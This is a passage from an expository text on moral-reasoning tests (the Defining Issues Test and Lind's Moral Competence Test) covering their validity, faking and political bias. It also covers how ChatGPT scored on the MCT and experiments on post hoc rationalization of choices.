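Scores rose with education on both tests, and the correlation with educational level was .69 on the DIT2 and .62 on the other test. But each level was made up of different people, and those who go on to graduate school differ from typical ninth graders in many ways besides age and schooling. The highest group was also unusual, with 37 dentistry students, 13 seminarians and three doctoral students in moral philosophy.

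The old checks passed 77 percent of the respondents and the new ones 96 percent. Trends were stronger under the new, looser checks because the old ones discarded 58 percent of the ninth graders and only 8 percent of the graduate and professional students, which left fewer low scores and a narrower range. The stronger trends don't show that the additional ninth graders answered thoughtfully. Random ranking also gives a score in the twenties on a dilemma like Heinz, so some careless answers could look much like those of a typical ninth grader.

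Nearly all the improvement in the test came from the new scoring and checks, although Rest and colleagues had expected the updated stories to help. When they applied the same scoring and checks to the original dilemmas, the correlation with education was .68, almost the same as for the new ones. They concluded that there was nothing special about the Heinz dilemma. This is encouraging for anyone writing dilemmas that a respondent, or a language model, can't have seen before.

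### Seven tests of validity

The evidence that the DIT measures moral judgment comes from hundreds of studies. Rest and colleagues organize these studies under seven criteria, which together form their working definition of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the trait it is meant to measure.

| Criterion | Main finding for the original DIT |
|---|---|
| Scores distinguish groups by age and education | Education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in mixed samples |
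| Scores rise as people are retested | Gains from the first to the last year of college average .80 standard deviations |
| Scores are related to cognitive measures | Correlations with moral comprehension are in the .60s |
| Moral education raises scores | Gains average .41 standard deviations after dilemma discussions and .09 in comparison groups |
| Scores are related to behavior | 32 of 47 measures showed a significant link |
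| Scores are related to political attitudes | Correlations are typically .40 to .60 |
| Scores are reliable | Internal consistency and retest figures are in the high .70s to low .80s |

The Center for the Study of Ethical Development now reports a significant link for 37 of 47 measures of behavior. Most of the measures showed a link by either count, though a significant link can be weak.

Several of these findings, like some of those for the interview, would also hold for a good vocabulary test. In 1995 the psychologists Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued that the DIT was just another measure of verbal ability. Rest and colleagues replied that researchers had been testing this since the 1970s. In one study, the DIT still correlated at .51 with moral comprehension after the researchers controlled for a general aptitude test. Rest and colleagues defend the test by pointing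 to the combination of findings, which is harder to explain away than any single one. The link with political attitudes is as ambiguous as it was for the interview.

None of the seven criteria requires that the items someone ranks highly influenced their verdict. The criterion of a link with behavior comes closest, but a trait can predict what people do even if they didn't reason from the items they endorse.

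### Why people recognize more than they can state

Kohlberg's interviewers rarely found postconventional reasoning in any country, but the college seniors in the 1999 study gave postconventional items about a third of their ranking points on the DIT. Part of this difference comes from the test formats. Interviewees get no credit for a principle they never mention, while DIT respondents who rank items at random still give postconventional items about a quarter of their points on the Heinz dilemma. The seniors were not far above that level, though the graduate and professional students, at 53.9, were clearly well above it.

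Better evidence comes from testing the same people in both ways, as Rest did in his 1973 doctoral dissertation. According to Narvaez and Bock, he showed people statements typical of each stage and asked them to restate each one and judge how convincing it was. He then compared the results with interviews of the same people. People could understand statements from stages above the one they mostly used when speaking for themselves, and they tended to prefer the highest stage they understood.

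*Does It Matter How One Assesses Moral Reasoning?*, an article in *Business & Society*, also reports higher scores on a recognition test than on a production task and calls the recognition scores "inflated". They are inflated only if the production task shows a person's true level. Narvaez and Bock think instead that interviews underestimate what people know. The size of the gap can't show which view is right because the tests don't share a scale. Elm and Weber point out that the DIT produces no stage score to compare with an interview's.

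The two tests nevertheless put people in a similar order. Elm and Weber describe the correlations between them as consistently high, though they don't give a figure. Scores can correlate highly despite a large gap between them, just as adding ten points to everyone's exam mark would leave the ranking unchanged. A high correlation also doesn't make the tests interchangeable. Stevens (1977), in *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning*, gave both to people aged 15 to 72. The scores were related in similar ways to age, sex and education, but Stevens concluded from further analysis that the tests measured different things. That study used an earlier version of Kohlberg's scoring, so some of the difference may have disappeared with the final manual.

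Rest and his colleagues explain the gap by tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words, as when an excellent athlete is a poor coach. They also compare the two tasks to remembering an old telephone number, which is easier to pick from a list than to recall. But the person once learned the correct number, while we have no record that someone who picks a postconventional item already had the idea.

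In one comprehension test, people read a paragraph that makes a moral argument and choose which of four sentences best captures it. Among 140 people ranging from junior high school to graduate school, the number of correct choices correlated at .67 with the P score. People with higher P scores therefore tend to understand moral arguments better, as the tacit knowledge explanation predicts. But the wide range of education levels probably strengthens the correlation, since older students read better in general. Among 96 adults aged 25 to 28, the correlation was only .34.

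The rival explanation is that people are drawn to abstract wording. "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" sounds more serious than a question about whether Mustaq is brave enough to steal, even to someone who has no clear idea what it means. Rest's account of development is compatible with this explanation, because he concluded that people begin to prefer statements from a new stage before they fully understand them, and can produce such reasoning themselves only later. An early preference might be the first sign of tacit understanding or a response to impressive language.

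The meaningless items rule out the crudest version of this explanation, because most people who take the test seriously don't rank nonsense highly. They don't rule out a milder version, in which a respondent rejects "the epitome of eating" but still ranks the real postconventional items a little higher because of their tone. To separate meaning from style, a researcher could rewrite the postconventional items in plain words, such as "Does a starving person's right to eat matter more than the law?", and the personal interest items in abstract language. If respondents' rankings followed the ideas, that would support the tacit knowledge explanation.

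The order in which people prefer the stages doesn't show which explanation is right. *Stages of moral judgment development*, a statistical analysis of 55,319 completed tests, found that the order in the responses fitted Kohlberg's stage model well. But the items also tend to become more abstract as the stages rise, so a preference for abstract items could produce much the same order.

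## Raising the score by pretending

People may favor abstract wording without realizing it, or they may choose it deliberately to make a good impression. In the 1970s, psychologists began to test whether people could raise their DIT scores this way. They asked some respondents to answer as people of the highest principles, and others as philosophers or political radicals. The results started a long dispute over whether the P score measures moral development or political identity.

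### Controls for social desirability

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that will make a good impression. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, traced it to a need for approval and built a scale to measure that need. They looked for behavior that people approve of but rarely practice, and chose 33 statements that respondents mark as true or false of themselves. A respondent earns a point for marking "I have never intensely disliked anyone" as true or "I like to gossip at times" as false. Someone with a high score is probably describing themselves as they would like others to see them.

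An earlier scale had taken its statements from a clinical inventory, so a student could earn points for denying that he slept badly. Most students do sleep well, so a high score might show only that they were healthy. Crowne and Marlowe's statements avoid this problem. The scores are also stable, correlating at .89 when 31 students retook the test after a month. But an approval seeker and the rare person who really never gossips can get the same score. This is a problem for research on morality, because the most conscientious respondents could be mistaken for the least honest.

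Researchers can also limit faking by promising anonymity, which leaves respondents nobody to impress except themselves. They can use forced choice, which makes respondents pick between equally flattering statements. They can also connect people to a machine and falsely tell them that it detects lies, so that lying seems more embarrassing than giving an unflattering answer. None of these methods is foolproof, and Zickar and Drasgow write in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement* that desirability and lying scales have had limited success in identifying dishonest respondents. The DIT's ranking task is a kind of forced choice, but its items are not equally flattering. Rest relied on the meaningless items to catch people who choose by style.

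A near-zero correlation between moral reasoning scores and a desirability scale would be weak evidence that people aren't pretending, because people disagree about which moral answers look good. Kunka describes a 1979 study by Meehan, Woll and Abbott of another questionnaire, Robert Hogan's Survey of Ethical Attitudes, on which conservatives tend to score high and liberals low. When the researchers asked 25 people simply to make a favorable impression, 12 raised their scores, eight lowered them and five didn't change. All of them may have been trying to impress, but the increases and decreases partly offset each other. Experiments that tell people whom to imitate avoid this problem.

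### Faking good and answering as a philosopher

McGeorge published an early experiment of this kind on the DIT in 1975. *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes three groups who each took the test twice. One group followed the standard instructions both times. The other two followed them once and tried to "fake good" or "fake bad" the other time. Those who faked bad lowered their scores, but those who faked good did not significantly raise theirs. Hau's *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* similarly reports that Chinese junior high school students couldn't raise their scores by pretending to have high principles of justice.

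Rest took McGeorge's result as evidence that the DIT measures development. People can choose worse reasons on purpose because they have passed through the lower stages and can see what is wrong with them, but they can't pick out better reasons from a stage they haven't reached.

A simpler explanation is that an instruction to fake good tells people to do what they were already doing. The standard instructions ask them which considerations matter most, so they presumably already choose the reasons they think best. Their scores would therefore stay the same even if they could identify the postconventional items but disagreed with them.

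In 1976, Yussen asked people to answer as an "average philosopher" would, and their P scores went up. Rest replied that they had picked the abstract items because those sounded like the way they imagined philosophers talk, without seeing why those items were better. Rest may well be right, but that would still mean people can raise a P score by paying attention to style.

Kunka also saw a tension in Rest's position. Rest had suggested in 1973 that people can recognize better reasoning before they can produce it, in which case McGeorge's respondents should have been able to recognize it too. Rest had also considered whether people were responding to the wording. That would remove the inconsistency, but also some of the evidence that higher stages seem better to people.

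### Answering as a radical

Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) gave the test to people who described themselves as right-wing, moderate or left-wing. The respondents answered once for themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical. When answering for themselves, left-wing respondents had the highest postconventional scores and right-wing respondents had the highest Stage 4 scores. All three groups raised their postconventional scores to the same level when answering as a radical, and their Stage 4 scores to the same level when answering as a conservative.

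Emler and his colleagues inferred that conservatives can give postconventional answers but choose not to. On this view, the P score distinguishes two political outlooks, neither of which is more advanced. This view also explains McGeorge's result. If conservatives believe that their own answers are the good ones, they have no reason to choose liberal answers when told to fake good, but they do when told to answer as a radical.

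Hogan went further and held that people use any questionnaire to tell others who they are, as they do in conversation. Someone who follows the standard instructions still has an audience in mind, though nobody has specified one. Hogan saw no sharp line between authentic and pretended answers, because people present themselves differently to different audiences every day.

Thornton and Thornton (1983) defended the developmental view by arguing that right-wing respondents could have found the radical answers by looking for cues, such as fancy, vague wording or a hint that the existing order is unjust. Kunka similarly suggests that respondents could have relied on political stereotypes. A conservative who reads an item asking whether laws stand in the way of someone's most basic claim may know that a radical would rank it highly without knowing what argument the radical would give for it.

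Cue-matching is a plausible explanation, but Kunka points out that it also casts doubt on the scores of sincere test-takers. If a conservative can get a radical's score without understanding the items, so can a sincere liberal who picked up her opinions from friends and never thought them through. (The same doubt applies to a language model whose post-training rewarded good-sounding answers.) Cue-matching would therefore weaken the case for the DIT but not for Kohlberg's theory, which could be true even if the test measured moral reasoning badly.

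Both sides also appealed to Rest's 1973 data on who understood which arguments. Emler noted that four of the 12 people at Stage 4 understood postconventional arguments, compared with three of the six at Stage 5. The Thorntons replied that he had looked only at each person's main stage. Only one of the 16 people who never reasoned above Stage 4 understood the postconventional arguments, and 12 of the 15 people who understood them also used some postconventional reasoning. This is better evidence that understanding and use go together, but the sample is tiny. Rest had also used an early version of Kohlberg's scoring. Kunka suspected that the stricter later rules would move some people down to Stage 4 without changing what they understood, which would strengthen Emler's case.

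The same data are also hard for Emler to explain. If people favor the arguments of their own political side, conventional reasoners should have disliked the postconventional statements, but they tended to prefer them. Kunka thinks the most plausible explanation is that they liked the abstract wording. Both sides therefore need the wording to explain the results that don't fit their theories.

The dispute continued for years. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* reports a role-playing study of 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture. The results favored Emler's interpretation. Barnett, Evens and Rest returned to the question in 1995, and Emler and two colleagues published a reply in 1998.

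### Accounting students disagree

Accounting researchers often use the DIT to study professional ethics. Bernardi and colleagues summarize three studies by Fisher and Sweeney. In the first two, with 112 and 137 accounting students, P scores rose when students answered as an extreme liberal and fell when they answered as an extreme conservative, much as Emler had found.

In the third study, from 2001, Fisher and Sweeney didn't ask anyone to play a role. They gave some of their 221 students the standard instructions. They told the others that the DIT measures moral judgment and asked them to identify the statements "designed to represent the highest level". Liberals scored higher than moderates and conservatives under the standard instructions. These political differences disappeared under the new instructions, with conservatives scoring higher than under the standard ones and liberals somewhat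 lower, though the evidence for the liberals' drop was weak (p < .10).

Fisher and Sweeney concluded that the test normally understates the moral reasoning of conservatives and overstates that of liberals. Their experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because a student can guess what a test designer had in mind without agreeing with it or understanding the argument behind it. It does show that a low P score under the standard instructions doesn't mean that someone can't find the postconventional items. It may also help explain McGeorge's result, since the average could have stayed roughly the same if some of his respondents scored higher and others scored lower.

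Bernardi and colleagues did not find the role-playing effect. They asked 115 business students to answer as an extreme liberal or an extreme conservative, and P scores did not change significantly in either role. They suspected that Fisher and Sweeney had measured politics badly by using a seven-point scale and counting only the midpoint as moderate. In a separate sample of 569 students, 31 percent got a different political label under this rule than under a nine-point scale with three points each for liberals, moderates and conservatives.

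However, the choice of scale can't explain the conflict, because Bernardi and colleagues still found no significant shift when they regrouped their 115 students by Fisher and Sweeney's rule. Differences between the students are a more likely cause. Bernardi's students were in their first two years of college and had an average P score of 27.4, compared with 38.2 for the older students in Fisher and Sweeney's first study. A score of 27.4 is close to what random ranking would produce on a dilemma like Heinz. Students who barely distinguished between the types of item when answering for themselves may not have distinguished between them when playing a role either.

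Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001) reported the same lack of effect for 98 students in *DIT scores and political ideology*. This earlier conference paper by the same researchers adds little independent evidence, because it also used students from three private institutions and the samples may overlap.

### Expecting to justify an answer

Role-playing shows what people can do when told to pretend, but it doesn't show that they adjust their answers without being told to. Kunka designed an experiment to test this, using a method from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock had asked students for their opinions on controversial issues after warning some of them that they would have to justify their answers to another student. Those who expected to face a liberal gave more liberal opinions than unwarned students, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Their private notes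 changed much less, which suggests they adjusted what they reported more than what they thought.

Kunka used three DIT dilemmas in place of Tetlock's issues and a university instructor in place of the other student. He divided 135 undergraduates into conservatives, moderates and liberals. A third of each group expected to defend their answers to a consistently conservative instructor and a third to a consistently liberal one. Kunka promised the rest anonymity.

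The most informative comparison is between conservatives who expect a liberal instructor to read their answers and conservatives who expect no reader. Under Rest's theory, liberals could move down to Stage 4 answers, which they would already understand, but conservatives could not move up just because of who will read their answers. Anyone who attributed such a rise to cue-matching would have to admit that ordinary scores might include it too. If the scores didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, since people who expect an argument sometimes hold their views more firmly or shift toward the middle.

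Kunka thought this kind of pressure would be a particularly serious problem for Kohlberg's interview. Interviewees sit across from an examiner who accepts the theory, and they may pick up on what the examiner hopes to hear.

### Do the scores measure more than politics?

Kunka's anonymous group shows that DIT scores can closely follow political attitudes when respondents expect no audience. The table gives the average ranking points the group's 45 students assigned to each type of item.

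| Students' political attitudes | Stage 4 items | Postconventional items |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Moderate | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Liberal | 8.7 | 13.4 |

Kunka had grouped the students with a 50-item attitude inventory, and those who scored as more conservative on it tended to have lower P scores (a correlation of -.43). Yet the P score was almost unrelated to how liberal or conservative the students called themselves on social issues (.04). Within the inventory, lower P scores went with disapproval of sexual freedom and pleasure-seeking (-.44), but only weakly with support for harsh punishment and military strength (-.12). That weak correlation is surprising if the P score mainly reflects rejection of "law and order" politics, although 45 students are too few to be confident about differences between subscales.

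*Moral judgment personality and attitude to authority* found a similarly selective pattern in adolescents. Those with more conservative political attitudes had lower DIT scores, but scores were unrelated to attitudes towards particular authorities, such as parents, police and government.

Kunka also tested whether people's opinions affect their ratings. Respondents are supposed to rate how important an issue is, regardless of which side they take. He turned 33 of the 36 items into statements, such as "Only God should decide when a person's life should end", and asked the students whether they agreed. For 16 of the 33, agreement was related to the importance rating they had given the original item. This relationship was about twice as common for Stage 4 items as for postconventional ones. Some importance ratings therefore seem to reflect agreement, which is a matter of content, although the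 test is meant to measure the structure of respondents' reasoning.

Rest and colleagues counted the test's link with politics in its favor, because they thought people use moral judgment to form views on public policy. In the study that introduced the DIT2, respondents also completed a 40-item questionnaire on civil liberties issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of suspects. Rest and colleagues then calculated partial correlations to estimate how closely test scores and policy views are related among people with similar levels of religious fundamentalism and political conservatism. The partial correlation was .40 for the original P score and .51 for the DIT2's N2 score, so the scores account for about 16 and 26 percent, respectively, of the variation in policy views that fundamentalism and conservatism leave unexplained.

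This is good evidence that a DIT score is more than a political label, but weaker evidence that the score is free of political attitudes, because the researchers measured conservatism with a single five-point self-rating. In Kunka's sample, a similar self-rating was unrelated to the P score, while the detailed inventory was clearly related to it. Controlling for a self-rating can therefore miss much of a person's politics.

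The policy questionnaire is itself political. High scorers favor civil liberties, and its author chose the controversial items because they best separated members of a pro-civil-liberties organization from people who backed rights more selectively. A test that measured only liberal attitudes might produce similar partial correlations if it measured them in more detail than a five-point scale does. Education could also contribute, because the sample ranged from ninth graders to graduate students and the calculation didn't control for education.

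*Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test* (Han, 2023) looked for bias in the items of a simplified version of the test. More than 1,400 students at a university in the southern United States judged three dilemmas and chose among three reasons on each of 24 items. Han first checked for measurement invariance, meaning that answers reflect the underlying trait in the same way in every group. He then checked whether people with the same estimated level of moral reasoning answered any item differently depending on their politics, religion or gender. He found no meaningful bias in either check, but noted that the original DIT and the DIT2 still need the same checks.

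Han's result makes it unlikely that a few badly written items produce the political differences in that version. But his method can't detect a political lean that all the items share, because it uses the same items to estimate each person's level of moral reasoning. If every postconventional reason appealed to liberals because of their politics, liberals would receive higher estimates, and each item would still look fair compared with the others. To find a shared lean, researchers would need items that separate principle from politics, such as principled arguments for conservative verdicts.

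## Scoring consistency across arguments for and against one's own view

In 1978, the German psychologist Georg Lind published the Moral Judgment Test, now called the Moral Competence Test (MCT). Respondents judge what someone did in a dilemma and then rate arguments for and against it. Each side has one argument for each of Kohlberg's six stages, so both sides include principled arguments. Lind's idea is that someone who reasons about a moral question will value a good argument even when it supports the other side.

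### Rating the other side's arguments

The test has two dilemmas. In one, two workers steal evidence against their company, and in the other, a doctor performs euthanasia. *Principle-based structured case discussions*, a study of medical students, describes the procedure. For each dilemma, respondents first mark their opinion of the action on a scale from -3 to +3. They then rate six arguments for the action and six against it, from -4 ("I strongly reject") to +4 ("I strongly accept").

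Two invented Stage 4 arguments show how opposing sides can appeal to the same stage. Someone might condemn the workers because a society can't function if employees break the law whenever they feel wronged. Someone else might defend them because the company was breaking the law and somebody had to make sure the law was enforced. Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, reports that several experts on Kohlberg's stages reviewed the real arguments, which he then revised so that each clearly represented one stage.

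Lind chose this task because experiments Keasey published in 1974 suggested that most people are bad at it. They accept arguments that agree with them and reject the rest, which Lind calls "opinion conformity" in *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*. Kohlberg's early interviewers had similarly challenged respondents by asking which reasons could justify the opposite decision. Lind complains that the later interview dropped these challenges and that the DIT never set respondents any moral task.

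Lind defines moral competence as the ability to solve conflicts through thinking and discussion, guided by one's moral principles, instead of through violence, deceit or submission. His test, the MCT, covers only a small part of this, the ability to rate other people's arguments by their moral quality. It also leaves out much of what "moral competence" covers in work on models, because respondents don't have to identify any considerations and their verdicts don't affect their scores.

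### The C-score

The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a respondent's ratings that the stage of the arguments accounts for:

C = 100 × [4 × Σ(M<sub>s</sub> − M)²] / Σ(x − M)²

Here x is each of the 24 ratings, M is their average, and M<sub>s</sub> is the average of the four ratings at stage s. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the overall average. The numerator is the same sum, with each rating replaced by the average for its stage.

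Suppose three people approve of both the theft and the euthanasia and give the same ratings in both dilemmas:

| Stage | Anna: supporting / opposing | Ben: supporting / opposing | Clara: supporting / opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -4 / -4 | +3 / -3 | +1 / -3 |
| 2 | -3 / -3 | +3 / -3 | +1 / -3 |
| 3 | -1 / -1 | +3 / -3 | +2 / -2 |
| 4 | +1 / +1 | +3 / -3 | +2 / -2 |
| 5 | +3 / +3 | +3 / -3 | +3 / -1 |
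| 6 | +4 / +4 | +3 / -3 | +3 / -1 |
| Variation due to stage | 208 | 0 | 16 |
| Total variation | 208 | 216 | 112 |
| C-score | 100 | 0 | 14 |

Anna rates arguments by their stage, whichever side they support. Ben rates them only by side, so his average is zero at every stage. Clara prefers higher-stage arguments on both sides, but her ratings depend more on whether an argument supports her view. Most people are more like Clara than Anna. Lind reports that average C-scores are rarely above 30, and *Moral judgment competence of midwifery students and its influencing factors* gives an average of 11.8 for 213 Chinese students.

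Lind (2017), in *From Donders' Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*, uses a similar pair of invented respondents to argue that a single rating is ambiguous. Both give the highest rating to a Stage 6 argument on their own side, and only their other ratings show that one of them likes it merely because it is on that side. In lecture slides, Lind labels the low-scoring pattern "rationalisation" and the high-scoring one "rationality", in which people use arguments to examine their decision. Anna's ratings don't show that she did this. She gave her verdict before she saw the arguments, so even a C-score of 100 doesn't show whether any of these reasons led to it (claim 2).

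The formula also gives a perfect score to some unimpressive answers. If Anna reversed all her ratings, so that she accepted Stage 1 arguments and rejected Stage 6 arguments, she would still score 100. This is because Lind chose to judge people by their own principles instead of the tester's. He reports their preferences among the stages separately. A respondent who rated every Stage 6 argument +1 and everything else 0 would also score 100, though she had barely distinguished between the arguments.

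If ratings have nothing to do with either stage or side, the expected C-score is 100 × 5/23, or about 22, because six small groups of ratings will differ by chance. Clara scores lower than that because favoring her own side adds so much to the total variation in her ratings. Yet Lind treats 20 as a critical threshold, above which people's behavior in experiments begins to show the influence of their moral orientations. A C-score in the low twenties could come from someone who partly overcomes their own opinion or from someone who isn't paying attention, so researchers need to look at the ratings.

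### Can people fake a high score?

Lind holds that people can't raise their C-scores by pretending, and that the MCT could not be called a competence test if they could. His main evidence is a comparison with the experiment by Emler and colleagues, in which conservatives raised their postconventional scores by answering as radicals. According to Lind, the same kind of instruction did not raise C-scores in research he described in a 2002 book. His 2017 and 2021 articles give no sample sizes or scores for this result, so their readers can't judge how large an increase the research could have missed.

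We would also expect this result from the instruction alone, whatever people are capable of. Suppose Ben had been a conservative who was told to answer as a radical. He would probably have swapped his +3s and -3s, and his score would have stayed at zero. To raise their C-scores, people would have to stop rating arguments by side, but playing a role only gives them a side to take. Hau found that people also failed to fake higher scores on the DIT.

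A stronger test would explain the scoring to respondents and ask them to rate by quality alone, much as Fisher and Sweeney asked accounting students to find the highest-level items in the DIT. Many people might do well, since Boom and colleagues found that Dutch and Russian students could put stage-typical statements in the predicted order. Lind could reply that anyone who succeeds must have the ability that the test measures. That is reasonable, but low scores would then show that people don't usually set their opinions aside when rating arguments, not that they can't.

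### Does a high score go with open-mindedness?

Lind tests the MCT against predictions from Kohlberg's theory, including that people will prefer the six types of argument in the order of the stages. He reports that nearly all studies find this order. There are 720 possible orders, so he puts the probability of a chance match at 1 in 720. But a taste for impressive wording could also produce the predicted order, as with the DIT, and this is a more serious rival explanation than chance.

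Lind also cites brain scans as evidence that C measures more than skill with language. While people worked on moral problems, a region at the front of the brain stayed active for longer in those with lower C-scores. The scans showed no such pattern for linguistic problems. This makes it less likely that C measures only verbal ability, but it doesn't show that high scorers weigh arguments more fairly.

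The most troubling evidence comes from the United States, where Biggs and Colesante gave the test to two samples totaling 772 people (*The Moral Competence Test*, 2015). The results met Lind's criteria, including the predicted order of preference. But after Biggs and Colesante controlled for which stages people preferred, those with higher C-scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic. Lind presents moral competence as a foundation of democratic life, so his theory implies nearly the opposite.

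Anna's ratings suggest how this could happen. She applies the same standard to every argument, regardless of the dilemma or the side, as either a fair-minded or a rigid person might. Lind holds that people with higher C-scores also prefer the higher stages more clearly. Controlling for stage preference removes that part of the score and leaves something closer to pure consistency, which may also be high in a dogmatist.

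Lind could object that this removes part of what he set out to measure, since he regards moral preferences and moral competence as inseparable aspects of the same behavior. The objection has some force, but the C-score is supposed to reflect competence whatever principles a person holds, so it should still predict something desirable among people with similar preferences.

Other research gives the score modest support. *Moral Competence and Moral Judgment Measures in Association with Indices of Impartiality* (Faiciuc, 2023) summarizes a 2016 study by Pohling and colleagues of German undergraduates. Students with higher C-scores tended to value conformity less (a correlation of -.21) and power less (-.24), which is some evidence against dogmatism. They also cared slightly more about the welfare of all people and nature (.12). These correlations are small, and they don't show whether consistency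 or a preference for higher stages accounts for them.

Faiciuc ran three studies of whether people show the same concern for strangers as for those close to them. The multiple-choice version of Gibbs's measure generally reflected this kind of impartiality better than the MCT did. Impartiality between arguments may therefore be only loosely related to impartiality between people.

### What the design offers for models

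When a model defends its verdict, a reader can't tell whether it would have recognized equally good reasons for the opposite one. Lind's design lets a researcher test this. In 2023, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues ran the MCT 50 times on each of two versions of ChatGPT, both now long out of date (*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, 2024). The table compares their results with the midwifery students' scores and with the scores that random ratings would produce.

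| Source of ratings | Mean C-score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| Midwifery students | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| Random ratings (calculated) | 21.7 | About 12 |

Rashid and colleagues classify both models' scores as "medium". *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* also credits its categories to Lind, but under them ChatGPT 3.5's score would be "low". Neither label shows that the model's scores were about what random ratings would give. The ratings themselves were not random, because on average the model accepted Stage 6 arguments (1.8) and rejected Stage 2 arguments (-0.7). But some of them were very unstable. For example, its rating of the Stage 5 argument against the workers averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 2.9 on a scale from -4 to +4.

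ChatGPT 4.0 scored clearly above the random level, but it consistently favored one side. On average, it rated the arguments against the workers at 2.9 and those in their favor at 0.7. If we apply Lind's arithmetic to its 12 average ratings for this dilemma, the side of the argument accounts for about 63 percent of the variation and the stage for about 31 percent. Rashid and colleagues took this kind of leaning as a sign that ChatGPT has an internal moral opinion, but the ratings don't show where the leaning came from.

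Rashid and colleagues considered the models' scores comparable to those of physicians in training, but Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima (2025), whose study first appeared as the preprint *Insights into Moral Reasoning Capabilities of AI*, found that humans consistently outscored chatbots on the MCT. Both could be right, because average scores differ a lot between groups of people, and whether a model outscores humans depends heavily on which humans take the test.

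A high score from a model would also be harder to interpret than one from a person. Lind wrote each argument to be typical of its stage, so a program could identify each argument's stage from its vocabulary and rate all arguments at the same stage equally. It would score 100, like Anna, without assessing whether any argument made sense. The test may also have been in the model's training data. Lind points out that it has hardly changed in over 40 years, and there are versions in almost 40 languages. Rashid and colleagues did not know whether the two dilemmas were in ChatGPT's training data.

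The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models' postconventional scores on the DIT fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. The reviewers consider this consistent with models matching the form of an answer instead of reasoning from principles.

The MCT is hard for people because they want their own side to win. Anna is impressive largely because rating an opponent's argument fairly takes some restraint, which a system that leans neither way wouldn't need. If a newer model favored one side less than ChatGPT 4.0 did, it might be weighing the arguments more fairly, or its developers might have trained it not to take sides.

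Researchers could test whether a model weighs arguments by adding flawed ones in the same style. For example, two Stage 6 arguments for the doctor's action could both appeal to respect for the patient's wishes, but one could rely on a wish the patient never expressed. A model that compares the arguments with the story should rate that one lower. But its C-score would then fall, because any difference in ratings between arguments at the same stage lowers the score. A thoughtful person who gives the law more weight in a theft than at a deathbed loses points for the same reason.

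The opposing arguments are therefore more useful for studying models than the C-score is. They highlight in advance what matters morally, as do the scenarios in most of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, but they allow a simple experiment. A researcher could insert a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, collect the model's ratings of the arguments, and then repeat the test with the opposite verdict. If the higher ratings switched sides with the verdict, the model would be favoring arguments that supported whichever verdict was already in the conversation.

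## When people invent reasons after the verdict

None of the tests described so far can show that someone's stated reasons brought about the verdict (claim 2). Psychologists have studied that question by changing something that affects people's choices, asking people why they chose as they did, and comparing the answers with the real cause. Giving reasons that did not bring about the verdict is called post hoc rationalization.

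Inventing a reason after a verdict is different from being unable to say what guided the verdict, as when someone answers "I don't know, it just seems wrong." Experiments designed to produce either failure provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary life.

### How well people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

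People can be just as wrong about what influences their conduct when it matters morally. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Their participants denied that the other witnesses had influenced them, no matter how Latané and Darley asked.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they share with their culture rather than any memory of how they chose. If so, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's choice as well as the person can.

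Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read an application for a job as a crisis counselor. The versions differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application were given a one-line description of each detail and predicted how it would affect the ratings. The table gives the correlations.

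| Quality rated | Readers' reports with actual effects | Readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likability | -.31 | .89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

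The low correlations are less conclusive than they look. Each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. Also, the "actual effects" are differences between groups of readers, but each reader reported only on herself. If the spilled coffee put one woman off as much as it charmed another, both could report this correctly and the average effect would still be zero.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The shoppers' explanations may also have been incomplete rather than false. If people examined the stockings from left to right, the last pair might have felt finer because it came last. A shopper who said she chose the finest knit would then have given her real reason without realizing that the pair's position had made it feel finer.

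A larger set of experiments from 2025 had more favorable results. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the average person, the two sets of weights correlated at .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and at .57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices and were paid for accuracy did worse, so the participants passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set.

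The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for their participants and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, so participants did not have to notice an influence as unlikely as the position of a stocking. People may often know how they weighed the considerations and still miss influences that they would never count as considerations. A verdict about Heinz could depend on both considerations and unnoticed influences. Rest's use of such research against interviews is therefore strongest for influences that respondents would not recognize as reasons.

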